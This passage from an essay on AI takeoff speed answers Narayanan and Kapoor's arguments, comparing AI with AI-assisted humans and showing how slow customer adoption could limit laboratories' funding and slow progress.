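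Narayanan also argues that AI should be compared with people who use AI, because human ability has always depended on tools. By that standard, better AI also improves the people it is compared with, so the gap between human-level and superhuman AI could last as long as people still added something to what AI could do alone. This comparison is reasonable for thinking about jobs but less useful for judging how much warning society would have. A laboratory could run a million copies of an AI that outperformed any unaided expert, whether or not an expert working with them would do slightly better.

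Slow diffusion could still delay takeoff by reducing laboratories' funding. Laboratories pay for chips with revenue and with investment that depends on expected revenue, so they would have less to spend on the next training run if customers stopped buying more AI because their own organisations couldn't adapt. Sales are growing several-fold a year, so this hasn't happened yet. A shortfall would matter less if copies of an AI could find much better algorithms on the chips a laboratory already owns, because takeoff could go ahead with few new customers. But if each advance needs a much larger data centre, progress depends on customers' budgets, chip factories and new power stations, and the slow changes that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would affect the laboratories too.
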